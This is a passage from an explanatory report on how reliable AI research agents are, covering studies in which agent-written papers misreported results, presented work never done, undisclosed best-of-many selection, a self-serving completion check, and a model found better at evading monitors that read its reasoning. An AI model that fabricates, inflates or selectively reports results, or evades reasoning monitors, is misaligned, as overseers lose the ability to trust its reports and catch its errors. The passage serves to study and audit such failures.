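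None of the 135 papers met the scientists' standards, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work the agent hadn't done. Cruder cheating was rare, with only two papers presenting numbers typed into the code as if the agent had computed them.

A paper failed if it broke any one of about 18 rules, so although Claude Opus 5.5 followed 90% of the rules, only 4 of its 15 papers passed. GPT-6 Astra had 11 papers pass and GPT-5.6 Sol had 6. The other six agents had none, and still would have had none if the researchers had let each paper break a tenth of the rules.

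GPT-6 Astra both judged the papers and came first, which raises the possibility of favouritism. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026). It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, but also ranked OpenAI's agents above Anthropic's. Favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, though the sample was small. The figure of 114 is less reliable, because a different judge might have failed far fewer papers.

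Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real results from a different experiment, measure or run. The other fifth had no source in the files. The agents may have invented these numbers, or computed them without saving them. The misplaced numbers may be accidental, or may have been substituted to make the results look better. One way to tell would be to count how often they improved the results.

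Many of the false claims seem to come from weak checking. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments off the list it used to launch the runs. It then wrote a program that used the same list to check that everything had finished, and the program reported 41 out of 41 complete. This looks like an honest error, but it favours the agent, and a reader of the final paper couldn't have spotted it.

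Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their records show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the study's author removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, which found made-up or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected.

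These rates are a poor guide to how often system cards are wrong. Running a fixed set of questions through a harness is much easier than original research in plasma physics, and a developer's staff can check the output. The errors that matter most for system cards probably occur in the work around the harness, such as deciding which runs were valid and explaining an odd score.

### How agents compare with Epoch's staff

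Epoch AI, which reran developers' science scores, has tested whether models could do its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake by Astra that is especially relevant to danger tests. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a test of weapons knowledge, the same accidental weak elicitation would have made a dangerous model look safe.

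Epoch repeated the comparison with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

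An agent that stops at its first attempt avoids choosing the best of ten but also fails to look for its own mistakes. Its preference for its own work could do more damage, because developers may use models to grade answers as well as to produce them. A model that grades its own answers too generously will get too high a score, even when every run is valid and staff report all of them. Epoch's tasks come from a single research group, so these problems may be larger or smaller at a developer. Still, the findings fit the weak self-checking that Lee and colleagues saw in a very different kind of work.

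### What a complete record can catch

Agents have one clear advantage over people because a developer can record everything they do, including any decision to drop a test. Two employees could make that decision in a conversation that nobody can search later. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing an agent's full reasoning, data and code, at least temporarily, so that others can search them for incompetence or fraud.

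Luo and colleagues measured how much access to logs and code helps an AI auditor detect flaws in research. They asked the auditor to judge whether research projects contained a particular flaw, which was present in half of them. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Even the auditor with full records would be hard to use in practice. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270. More than three in four flags would be false, so a person would have to check each one.

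A newer auditor did much better on an easier problem. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that keeps detailed records of where each claim came from. The researchers took 50 of its claims, inflated 25 of them and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. It scored 0.965 on a scale where 1 means catching every altered claim without flagging any unaltered ones. The problem was easier because an inflated number contradicts the record. If a system reports only the best of ten genuine runs, the number matches the record, so an auditor would have to notice the other nine runs as well as check the number.

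Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that software that only checks whether a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepts 87% to 95% of numbers that came from the wrong source. They built a stricter checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. When it certified a number, it was right 92% of the time. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the others were also sound. A developer could use it to reduce human checking, as long as nobody treats uncertified numbers as false.

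These audits need good records, which agents often fail to keep. In 128 of the 135 papers that Lee and colleagues studied, the files or records that the instructions asked for were inadequate. Some papers lacked, for example, a dated plan written before the tests or a list of everything the agent had tried. The harness should therefore write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Records of a model's reasoning may also become less useful, since OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

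Developers can also rerun an agent from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first time. Luo and colleagues' method of reversing the scores would work well here. A developer could give an agent the records of a hacking test with a danger threshold just above the average score, then give a fresh copy the same records with the threshold just below it. If the agent recommends excluding more of the high-scoring runs when the average is above the threshold, it is biased towards reassuring results. By repeating this hundreds of times with varied instructions, the developer could find out whether the bias comes from the agent or from how staff phrase their requests. The records should look like ordinary work so that the agent doesn't recognise the exercise as a test.

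Even complete records of every agent's work would leave out some of what people do. If an employee asks ten agents to analyse the same safety test and forwards the most reassuring report, each agent's log may be complete and accurate. To detect the selection, an auditor would need to see all ten logs and know which report the employee forwarded.
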